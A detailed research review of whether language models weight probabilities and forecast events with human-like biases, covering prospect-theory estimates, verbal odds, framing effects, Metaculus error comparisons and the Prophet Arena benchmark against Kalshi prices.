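Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, applied this method to nine models, presenting each of 56 gambles 100 times. The model accepted or rejected seven sure amounts, and a second round narrowed the range between the last rejection and the first acceptance. A model qualified only if its choices were consistent, so one that accepted $10 also had to accept $20. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo qualified. Neither distorted probabilities for gains. For losses, GPT-4 Turbo overweighted small probabilities even more than people do.

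The result for losses may partly reflect confusion about the task. Ross and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes acted against its stated strategy when facing losses. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) reports that the newer GPT-4o, under the same procedure, often misread the size of the sure amounts in losing gambles. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to name the sure amount itself, its γ was statistically indistinguishable from 1 for both gains and losses. However, that prompt also told it to think step by step, which encourages calculating the expected value.

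In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) found a similar split between gains and losses in another model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a γ of 1.00 for gains and 0.80 for losses. A 5% chance of a loss gets a weight of 8.6% at 0.80, compared with 11.1% at 0.69, the classic human value for losses.

### Newer models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people. They estimated γ at 0.79 for people, 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.84 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These similar values are weak evidence that models share the human distortion, because the experiment used only three basic gambles, each offered as a gain and as a loss, and these cannot determine γ. In all three gambles of gains, the formula picks the option with the higher expected payoff whether it uses GPT-5.1's estimates (γ = 0.81, α = 0.87)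 or no distortion. An alternative version of the statistical model fit about as well but changed the human γ from 0.79 to 0.13. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the estimates as precise.

Their comparison of raw choices is more informative. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff. Conversational models resembled such an agent much less, and their choices changed with the order of the options. Among open models, versions trained for mathematical reasoning consistently came closer to maximising expected payoff than conversational versions did. Some of these pairs came from the same pretrained model, so learning from human writing does not by itself determine how a model handles odds.

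Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that Qwen3-4B, a small model, weighted probabilities with almost no distortion when its reasoning was switched on. But after a prompt told it to feel fear, it gave little weight even to high chances of winning. So the model could evidently use the odds correctly until the prompt stopped it from doing so.

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles, 256 times each. To try to prevent calculation, they either turned off reasoning or told the model not to compute expected values. The estimates of γ ranged from 0.58 to 3.65. Values above 1 mean the opposite of the human bias, with small chances almost ignored. For two of the models, the formula fit the choices too poorly for the estimates to mean much. The table gives some of the estimates from these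 experiments and the weight each implies for a 5% chance.

| Who chose | Source | γ | Weight on a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, gains | Tversky and Kahneman, 1992 | 0.61 | 13.2% |
| People | Ge and colleagues | 0.79 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Ge and colleagues | 0.81 | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ge and colleagues | 2.17 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Ge and colleagues | 0.89 | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, told not to calculate | Wang and colleagues | 0.81 | 8.3% |
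| GPT-5-Mini, told not to calculate | Wang and colleagues | 2.89 | 0.02% |
| Mistral-7B | Wang and colleagues | 0.58 | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Wang and colleagues | 0.87 | 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, gains | Corazzini and colleagues | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, losses | Corazzini and colleagues | 0.80 | 8.6% |

The most recent models come closest to maximising expected value, but the evidence on them covers only even odds. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure number of tokens. Someone who treated the 50% chance as 42%, the classic human weight, and had no other distortion would value the gamble at about 8.4 tokens instead of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol switched to the sure amount at 9.5, as a payoff maximiser would when the offers rise in whole tokens.

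Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.1 tokens when choosing for itself and at 8.0 when choosing for a person. The second figure looks like human probability weighting, but caution with someone else's tokens would also produce it. Most of the nine models tested in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) were cautious, preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value. Distinguishing caution from probability weighting requires testing gambles at several probabilities, including small ones.

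### Odds in words

News reports and expert comments often describe a chance as "likely" or "possible" without giving a number. To find out how models read such phrases, Wang and colleagues had them choose between two chances of winning $100, one stated as a number and the other described in words. They took the number at which a model chose each option half the time as its reading of the phrase. The table compares some of these readings with human ratings from an earlier study.

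| Phrase | People | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 95% | 71% | 61% |
| Likely | 80% | 65% | 50% | 46% |
| Possible | 60% | 55% | 4% | 4% |
| Unlikely | 25% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The lowest numerical chance on offer was 5%, so a reading of 3% or 4% means that the model nearly always took the numerical option, even at 5%. GPT-5-Mini was probably avoiding vague odds rather than interpreting "possible" as a chance below 5%. Tak and colleagues found similar behavior in Qwen3, which strongly preferred a known 50% chance to an unknown one. The readings therefore reflect both how the model interprets a phrase and how strongly it avoids vague odds.

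Wang and colleagues then replaced the numbers in the original gambles with phrases and estimated γ again for the five open models. When both options used phrases, Mistral-7B's γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33, so it went from overweighting small chances to underweighting them. Qwen2.5-32B's γ fell from 0.87 to 0.66, although the formula no longer fitted its choices well. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent attitude to risk depends on how the prompt expresses the odds.

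Wording may not account for all of this change, because the phrases often did not match the numbers they replaced. For Mistral-7B, "highly unlikely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but the model interpreted them as about 22% and 78%, after scaling to add up to 100%. For Qwen2.5-32B, the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% came to about 32% and 68%. The reworded gambles therefore lacked the small probabilities most needed to test for overweighting.

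### Changing the subject of the gamble

Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, varied the story around a gamble but kept the odds and payoffs the same. Five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, chose between a sure gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points. Each story had one version that described the choice as a chance to gain and another that described it as a way to limit a loss.

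The effect of this framing depended on the subject. In a championship game, the models took the safe option 89% of the time when the choice was about gains and 8% when it was about losses. In a career decision the effect reversed, with 42% choosing the safe option for gains and 87% for losses. In a business merger it nearly disappeared (62% and 66%). When Payne gave two of the models the same choices in purely mathematical form, there was no framing effect.

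This shows that the subject can change a model's choice even when the odds stay the same, but not that the model misjudged the odds. In the losing version of the championship story, the team was 15 points behind with two minutes left, so a coach who wanted to win would take the long shot. The models may have relied on general knowledge of sport instead of the stated payoffs.

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the subject, with 13 scenarios that included medicine, farming, investment and the autonomy of AI systems. Most models stayed close to expected value in nearly all of them. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six, most of all on AI autonomy, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious only when investing a teachers' pension fund. In one of its answers about the fund, Opus 5 worked out that the riskier investment had the higher expected return but rejected it,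 citing the harm a shortfall would do to retired teachers rather than the probability of a shortfall.

Neither study estimated a separate weighting function for each domain, so their results cannot show whether a model overweights small probabilities more in politics than in sport. A model might do so if it had inherited the pattern in Kalshi prices.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Gambles with stated odds test how a model uses a probability it is given, but a forecaster has to estimate the probability first. A model might treat a stated 5% as exactly 5%, yet forecast 15% for an election upset whose real chance is 5%. Another might correctly forecast 5% and still pay too much to bet on the upset.

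Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that the two abilities can develop separately. They gave models classic psychology questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs. One preference question, printed in full in a later version of the paper (2026), offers a choice between a 0.1% chance of $5,000 and a sure $5, and then the same choice with losses. Someone who overweights small chances will gamble for the gain but accept the sure loss, much like a person who buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

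Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences but more rational ones about beliefs. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 matched it on one. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, while Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly. The trend in preferences may not have lasted, since Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's full-size models moved towards risk neutrality between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6. Belief questions with textbook answers are easier than forecasting a real event.

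One experiment by Ge and colleagues is closer to forecasting because it had each model infer the odds from a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. GPT-5.1 still chose much like a payoff maximiser, while the conversational models moved much further from that standard. But the list still gave each model all the evidence it needed, in a form it could count. A question about a ceasefire or an election comes with no such list, so a model cannot avoid bias by multiplying a given probability by a payoff. The distortion that Cho and Koshiyama found appeared only when a scenario left the odds unstated.

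## Metaculus, 568 questions: do models and people err in the same domains?

Metaculus has recorded people's forecasts of real events, and the outcomes, since 2015. Spiro gave 568 of its questions to three language models and compared the errors of models and people by subject for about 250 of them. Before the launch of ChatGPT, the errors matched closely, which Spiro interprets as a sign that models inherited human biases. But the match depends heavily on 16 technology questions, and part of it would appear even if neither models nor people had biases that varied by subject.

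### Three models and a crowd

The questions resolved between January 2019 and December 2025, and each had at least 20 human forecasters. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three received the same prompt and no news articles.

The models gave their forecasts in 2025, so they may have learned some of the outcomes in training. As a check, Spiro removed the 154 questions (27%) on which all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%.

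| Forecaster | Brier score, all 568 questions | Brier score, 414 unflagged questions | Average forecast minus outcome | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.183 | 0.242 | +11.8 points | 0.115 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.161 | 0.212 | +7.1 points | 0.079 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.182 | 0.248 | +14.0 points | 0.149 |
| Metaculus community | 0.084 | 0.100 | not given | not given |

The models' real accuracy probably lies between the two Brier columns. The full set overstates it by including answers the models remembered. The reduced set understates it because the only questions removed were ones the models got right, including some that were just easy. On the reduced set, GPT-4o and Gemini did barely better than someone who always says 50%.

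The community was far more accurate, partly because people could follow the news and revise their forecasts. But later news may not explain the whole gap. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compared 15 newer models with prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The models' Brier scores were 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's, even when the market's score was based on prices from the date each model's training data ended.

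### The lean towards Yes

All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average. A lean towards Yes could explain this, but so could forecasts that are too close to 50% when most events are unlikely. In the second case, events forecast at 50% would still happen about half the time. In Spiro's data, events the models forecast at about 50% typically happened less than half the time, so the models probably leaned towards Yes. The evidence near 50% is limited, though. Claude made only three forecasts between 50% and 60%, and all three events happened.

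People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, which is called acquiescence bias. Models could have learned this from human writing, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to answer No in English. That experiment used nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts, not forecasts. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards Yes and others strongly towards No. A general tendency to agree therefore seems unlikely to explain the lean in all three of Spiro's models.

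### Errors by subject

To compare subjects, Spiro had two language models sort the questions into categories. The models agreed on 88%, and five categories had enough questions to use. For each category, Spiro averaged forecast minus outcome, with separate human averages for questions that resolved before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Few forecasters could have consulted a language model before then, so if human and model errors match on the earlier questions, it is unlikely to be because people copied models.

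| Subject | Questions before / after ChatGPT | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 20 / 11 | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Geopolitics | 90 / 19 | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 |
| Health | 34 / 6 | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 |
| Society | 31 / 15 | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 |
| Technology | 16 / 8 | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 |

The figures are in percentage points. Across the five subjects, the correlation between model and human errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT (p = 0.053) and −0.28 afterwards (p = 0.65). A permutation test of the change gave p = 0.92. Spiro suggests that models learned the early pattern from the same media and public debate that shaped the forecasters' views. The later drop could mean that forecasters noticed the models' errors and corrected for them, that the mix of questions changed, or that the difference is noise. Spiro calls the analysis suggestive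 rather than conclusive, partly because it has so few subjects.

With five data points, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.99. The result also depends on the technology questions. Without them, the early correlation falls to 0.55 (p = 0.45) and the later one rises to +0.41. Almost all of the reversal therefore comes from these 24 questions, on which the human error went from +25 points to −8.

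The averages are imprecise too. The community's Brier score implies that its error on a single question typically varies by about 29 points, so the standard error is about 7 points for an average over 16 questions and about 12 for an average over six. The +16.8 for health after ChatGPT is compatible with no bias. The paper is also inconsistent about its sample. The text gives 259 questions, but the table adds up to 250, and one list of categories includes "Science/Environment" where the table has "Society".

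The table measures directional bias, so even a reliable match would not show that models share the favourite–longshot bias. Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve Yes. One forecaster says 27% every time, while another says 90% on thirty questions and 0% on the rest. Both have an average error of +7 points, but only the second makes extreme forecasts, and its 90% forecasts are much too high. Le found that political prices on Kalshi sit too close to 50%. Testing whether models' forecasts do the same requires a calibration slope for each subject, and 16 questions are far too few to estimate one.

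### The same outcomes on both sides

The models' errors also correlated with each other, at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise, and contrasts their correlations with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found between members of human crowds.

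These correlations are hard to interpret because the same outcome enters both errors. If p₁ and p₂ are two forecasts and o is the outcome, the errors are p₁ − o and p₂ − o. Two forecasters who say 50% every time, without judging any of the questions, have identical errors of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1.

Even unrelated forecasts give a high figure. Suppose two random number generators each pick a probability between 0% and 100% for every question. Their forecasts are independent, but the correlation between their errors is

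Var(o) / [Var(o) + Var(p)]

If half the questions resolve Yes, the variance of the outcomes is 0.25. The variance of the random forecasts is 0.083, so the correlation is 0.75, close to the three models' average of 0.77. Real forecasts are not random, so 0.75 is only an approximate benchmark, but a correlation of 0.77 is not in itself evidence of shared bias. A fair comparison with people would need individual human forecasts on the same questions.

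The same problem affects the effective size of a group of forecasters. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, give the standard formula for k forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

With k = 3 and ρ = 0.77, this gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2 forecasters, although Spiro's paper reports 1.3. Three random number generators would also count as 1.2 forecasters. Averaging does little to reduce the forecasters' total error, as the formula correctly shows, because it can't remove uncertainty about the outcome. But the formula doesn't measure how much of their judgement the forecasters share.

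Even when errors are averaged within each subject, human and model errors can correlate without any shared bias, because both averages include the same unexpected outcomes. Suppose the crowd has no bias in any subject, and a model's disagreements with the crowd are unrelated to the crowd's errors. The model's error is then the crowd's error plus noise, and the two errors correlate at roughly the square root of the crowd's Brier score divided by the model's. With Brier scores of 0.084 for the community and 0.183 for GPT-4o, the correlation is about 0.68. The subject averages should correlate at about the same level if they cover the same questions.

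The model and human figures may not cover exactly the same questions, which could help explain the drop in correlation after ChatGPT. The table gives one model figure per subject, apparently for both periods together, and about three-quarters of the questions are early ones, so the model figures share more outcomes with the early human figures than with the later ones. If one early technology question had resolved Yes instead of No, the early human average for technology would have fallen by about 6 points and the model average by about 4, but the later human average would not have changed. On the assumptions above, this overlap alone would produce correlations of very roughly 0.6 before ChatGPT and 0.35 afterwards.

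### Answers the models may have known

All the questions in the early column resolved before GPT-4o's training data ended. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gives the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o as 30 September 2023. So the comparison is between people who forecast these events in advance and a model whose training data may have included the outcomes.

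Spiro argues that having the answers in its training data makes a model more accurate without pushing it towards Yes or No, so the real biases should be larger than the measured ones. This argument is reasonable for the overall lean, but less so for differences between domains. If election results get more press coverage than missed product launches, the training data will contain more answers to geopolitics questions than to technology questions. The model's average error will then look smaller in geopolitics even if its bias is the same in both.

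The models may also have seen the human forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasts from public sites can easily enter training data, which lets a model copy the crowd it is supposed to compete with. Memorising Metaculus forecasts could therefore be enough to make models err in the same domains as people.

Douven's results show how much known answers can affect scores. For the 11 models that could be checked, accuracy was 5 to 26 percentage points higher on questions that resolved before the model's cutoff. On the full set of 208 questions, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of the large commercial models. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, it was only 9% higher. The average forecast of all 15 models on those 94 questions had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always saying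 50%. Douven selected questions by date, which avoids the main weakness of Spiro's filter. That filter misses remembered answers that the models gave with less confidence and discards correct forecasts that did not come from memory.

### Comparisons that avoid the shared outcomes

The simplest solution is to compare the forecasts directly, without subtracting the outcomes. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* for 113 Metaculus questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. They gave each model the results of a search for relevant evidence and measured how far apart the models' probabilities were. The forecasts from GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Those from xAI's Grok 4 and an open model that the researchers had trained to forecast were further away.

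These differences affected accuracy. The researchers looked for the best combination of five forecasts, scored on a scale where always forecasting 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best score by about 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Some, but not all, leading models are therefore close to interchangeable. The similar models don't necessarily share a bias, because two perfect forecasters would also agree.

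Another solution is to keep the outcome fixed. The theory in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) concerns how human and model errors vary together once the true answer is known. For yes-or-no questions, that means calculating one correlation among events that happened and another among those that didn't. Every question in a group then has the same outcome, so the outcome cannot create a correlation. Some correlation would still reflect shared evidence, since some events are easier for everyone to foresee.

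Their results for real forecasts are harder to use. They report a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of people and GPT-5 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions from markets and time series. But the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, twice that of always saying 50%. Lu cites a human crowd score of 0.121 from the original ForecastBench study, so the 0.514 may reflect a problem with the data. When people and GPT-5 predicted the size of effects in 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and it fell to −0.34 with a prompt to reason as a contrarian.

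Multiple-choice tests allow a different comparison because two models can choose different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected if they chose wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. This method can't be used on yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same.

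Quiz questions with two possible answers can still show whether models fail on the same items. Begin and colleagues used questions designed around common human misconceptions and recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. Errors correlated at 0.68 between copies of one model and at 0.40 between different models. A common post-training step, which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Post-training is therefore a second source of shared errors, at least among copies of the same model.

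Forecasting models can also share errors when they were not trained on human writing about probability. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) describes 28 models that forecast the course of COVID-19. If their errors had been independent and unbiased, combining the forecasts would have reduced the error by about 97%. The actual reduction was 34%, mainly because the models tended to be wrong together.

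Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, provide the best evidence on whether models simply copy human errors. For each question, they took the difference between the model's forecast and an existing one, usually from a market or a crowd, and tested whether that difference helped correct the existing forecast. The difference is calculated without the outcome, so luck enters the calculation only once. If a model had copied the crowd and added random noise, its disagreements with the crowd would not help correct the crowd's forecast.

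On 4,974 questions, four models without access to news were all less accurate than the existing forecasts, and the best had a Brier score 25% higher. Combining their forecasts with the existing ones still improved the score by 3.4% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%), even compared with existing forecasts that had been recalibrated. The models had a combined weight of 0.20 in the markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in those with the most. The gain was similar on a later set of 1,173 questions, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. Models could still share many human errors while correcting a few. When the models could see the existing forecast, the value of their disagreements with it fell by about half, as it would if they had started to copy it.

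Cho and Koshiyama's test checks whether a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to 100%, so it doesn't require known outcomes. They ran it in six languages with 17 models. Optimism varied almost five times as much between models as between languages. Earlier research had found that writing is more positive in some languages than in others, but the models' answers did not follow that pattern. This counts against the simplest form of inheritance, in which a model takes its optimism directly from the tone of its training text. However, the test did not compare models with people, and its scenarios were not real events.

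None of these studies compares the biases of people and models by subject. Lu comes closest, reporting Brier scores in seven subjects for 12 models, using 464 Metaculus questions that resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Eleven of the models did better on politics than on economics. This suggests that the same subjects are difficult for different models, but Brier scores don't show the direction of the errors, and the comparison includes no human scores by subject.

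### Whether people copied the models

Spiro also tested for influence in the opposite direction. If forecasters had started to follow chatbots, any match in later years could come from people copying models. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. For each one, Spiro took the last community prediction before 1 November 2022 and the first after 1 February 2023, then fitted an equation for the change:

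change = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier prediction) + 0.023 × (model forecast − earlier prediction)

The second term allows for the crowd moving towards the truth as news arrived, and the third measures any additional movement towards the models. If a model's forecast was 50 points above the crowd's earlier prediction, the crowd moved about one extra point towards it. The 95% interval runs from about 1.4 points away from the model to 3.7 points towards it, so the effect could easily be zero (p = 0.36).

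Before this adjustment, changes in the community prediction had a correlation of 0.20 with the direction of the models' forecasts (p = 0.007). But both quantities are measured relative to the same earlier community prediction. If that prediction was temporarily too high, the crowd would later lower it and the models' forecasts would also appear low relative to it, even if nobody had consulted a model.

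The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. By the usual calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,300 questions. Spiro suggests that about 500 would give adequate power, but by the same calculation 500 would raise the chance only to about 46%.

The timing also made an effect hard to find, because the second prediction came only two months after the launch, before the models in the study existed. Spiro adds that Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters, and that a median barely moves when only a few people copy a chatbot. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether less experienced people absorb a model's errors.

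### Separate halves of the questions

A better test of inheritance would measure model bias and human bias on different questions, so that a surprising outcome would affect only one of the two measurements. Researchers would randomly split each subject's questions into two halves, average the models' errors in one half and the human errors in the other, and then correlate these averages across subjects. Swapping the halves and repeating with many random splits would use all the data.

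Questions that depend on the same event would have to go in the same half, because one surprise can settle several of them. A broad shock such as a pandemic could still affect both halves, which is a reason to assign whole periods to one half or the other. The models' training data should end before the questions open, and the human and model forecasts should have the same date.

With this design, chance errors in the averages would pull the correlation towards zero instead of raising it. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by correlating human errors in one half with human errors in the other, and doing the same for the models. Dividing the correlation between people and models by the geometric mean of these two correlations would correct for the effect.

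The test would need far more data than Spiro had. With errors as variable as those in the Metaculus sample, an average over 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points for people and 4 for models, so each subject area would need about 200 questions. The test would also need more subject areas. With five, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about −0.68 to 0.96. With thirty narrower ones, the interval would be about 0.17 to 0.73. Thirty areas with 200 questions each would require about 6,000 questions, slightly more than Tiwari and colleagues used in their main analysis.

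To test for the favourite–longshot bias, researchers would replace the average errors with calibration slopes, fitted to human forecasts on one half of the questions and model forecasts on the other. This would require even more questions, because slopes are harder to estimate than averages. If models have inherited the bias, their slopes should be highest in the subjects where human slopes are highest, which on Kalshi would be politics.

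## Prophet Arena: models and market prices on the same events

Spiro could compare models with people on only a few hundred Metaculus questions. Prophet Arena, a benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago and elsewhere, has more than a thousand events, each with a market price from the same moment as the model's forecast. The best models were about as accurate as the market, and most were better calibrated. But they saw the price before answering, so any bias they shared with traders could have come from the price rather than from their training.

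### From a Kalshi event to a forecast

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects 20 open events from Kalshi each day, favouring popular ones and a mix of subjects. An event such as "Who will win the 2025–26 NBA Championship?" contains a separate yes-or-no contract for each team. OpenAI's GPT-4o searches the web for ten recent sources and summarises them. Every model receives the same summaries and gives a probability for each contract. The models forecast again halfway to the event's close, then halfway through the remaining time, and so on.

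The prompt also includes each contract's last trading price, with a note that market data can show what traders currently believe but that the model should not rely on it alone. For example, before a football match between Real Madrid and Al Hilal in June 2025, the prices were about 74% for Madrid, 15% for a tie and 14% for Al Hilal. GPT-4o lowered Madrid to 70% and raised the tie to 20%, citing Madrid's new coach and uncertain line-up. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same sources, raised Madrid to 79%. It gave most weight to the expert analysis, betting odds and market prices, which all favoured Madrid, and also cited an injury to Al Hilal's top scorer.

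Disagreements can be much larger. According to the University of Chicago, forecasts of the probability that AI regulation would become US federal law before 2026 ranged from 35% to 75%.

### Better calibrated but no more accurate

The main results cover 23 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. The return is the average payout per dollar bet, so a return below 1 is a loss.

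| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 0.959 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 0.054 | 0.982 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.898 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | 0.884 |

GPT-5 had the best Brier score, but its lead over the market was well within each score's margin of error of about 0.006. Calibration differed more, and 18 of the 23 models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the market, including Llama 4 Scout, which was much less accurate.

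A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. Yang and colleagues give the example of two events with true chances of 90% and 10%. Bob says 50% for both. On average, half of them happen, so his ECE is zero, but his expected Brier score is 0.25. Alice says 100% and 0%. Her ECE is 0.10, but her expected Brier score is also 0.10, much better than Bob's.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these two qualities in 1973:

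Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely. Uncertainty depends only on the share of Yes outcomes, so it is the same for all forecasters answering the same questions.

The reliability term cannot be smaller than the square of the ECE, which gives a rough idea of how much calibration matters here. The squared ECE is 0.0048 for the market, 0.0018 for GPT-5 and 0.0009 for o3. If the true reliability terms are close to these minimums, better calibration improved GPT-5's Brier score by about 0.003 relative to the market's, which is its entire lead. It improved o3's score by about 0.004, but o3 still scored slightly worse than the market, so it must have had lower resolution.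 Recalibrating the market prices might therefore be enough to match GPT-5's score. The calculation is approximate, partly because the Brier score weights events equally, while the ECE formula weights contracts equally.

The market's ECE is also surprisingly high, given that sports made up 76% of the events and Le found an ECE of only 0.008 for sports on Kalshi. The difference may arise because Le counted trades, while Prophet Arena counts contracts, including any that people rarely trade. The last price of such a contract may be old. If so, some models may have looked better calibrated because they corrected stale prices, not because they avoided a bias that active traders have.

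Only two of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight beat the market on returns, though the researchers write that leading models do so consistently. The market's own return of 0.899 is also hard to interpret. The betting rule buys whichever side looks like better value given the forecaster's probability, and when that probability is the market price, both sides look equally good. In such ties, the rule buys Yes according to the main text but No according to an appendix. If the researchers followed the main text, 0.899 is the return from putting a dollar on Yes in every contract. That 10% loss would suggest that Yes contracts were overpriced, particularly those with low prices, as Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi.

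### Too moderate or too extreme?

The favourite–longshot bias would make forecasts too moderate. Yang and colleagues plotted stated probabilities against observed frequencies for o3, the best-calibrated model, and DeepSeek-R1, the worst. The two were similarly calibrated in the middle of the range, but below 10% and above 90%, o3 was almost always right and DeepSeek-R1 did much worse.

The error at the ends of the probability scale must have been mostly overconfidence. If a model gives events an average chance of 5%, its forecasts can be too high by at most 5 points, so any larger gap means the events happened more often than it predicted. The worst model's forecasts were therefore too extreme, which is the opposite of the favourite–longshot bias. The best model's forecasts had little error in either direction at the ends.

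A second comparison seems to point the other way. Among contracts that resolved Yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability as high as the market's, even when the price was close to a dollar. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market price. Yang and colleagues call the models conservative and attribute this to the news sources, but the comparison includes no forecasts made without those sources.

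Looking only at Yes outcomes can make a well-calibrated model seem too moderate. Suppose the market gives 90% to each of fifty events, of which 45 happen, and 10% to each of another fifty, of which five happen. A model with no information to distinguish the events assigns 50% to all of them. Both are perfectly calibrated, but for the fifty events that happen, the market's average probability is 82% and the model's is 50%. The model's average is lower because it has less information, even though it has no bias. A lean towards No would also lower its average on Yes outcomes.

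Yang and colleagues also suspect that the models lean towards Yes. On a sample of 100 events, they asked five models for the chances of Yes and No separately, then combined the answers. ECE fell for four of the five models. That would happen if the models gave too much probability to whichever outcome the question named, as Cho and Koshiyama found. But averaging two answers also reduces random noise, which could lower ECE by itself.

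The way researchers ask for a probability can also create errors. In another test on the same sample, each model answered each question Yes or No ten times, and the share of Yes answers served as its probability. GPT-5's Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.239 and its ECE from 0.020 to 0.071. This is likely because a model that would put the chance at 70% can answer Yes all ten times, which gives a forecast of 100%.

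These results don't establish whether the models' errors match the market's. Yang and colleagues report no calibration slopes for either, and the comparison of Yes outcomes shows only that the models were often more moderate than the price. That moderation made their forecasts better if the price was too extreme and worse if it was already too moderate.

### Subjects and timing

Because sports dominate the data, Yang and colleagues recalculated the scores on smaller sets with a more even mix of subjects. These are the Brier scores:

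| Forecaster | 816 events, mostly sports | 250 events, half sports | 152 events, a quarter sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Market price | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.210 |

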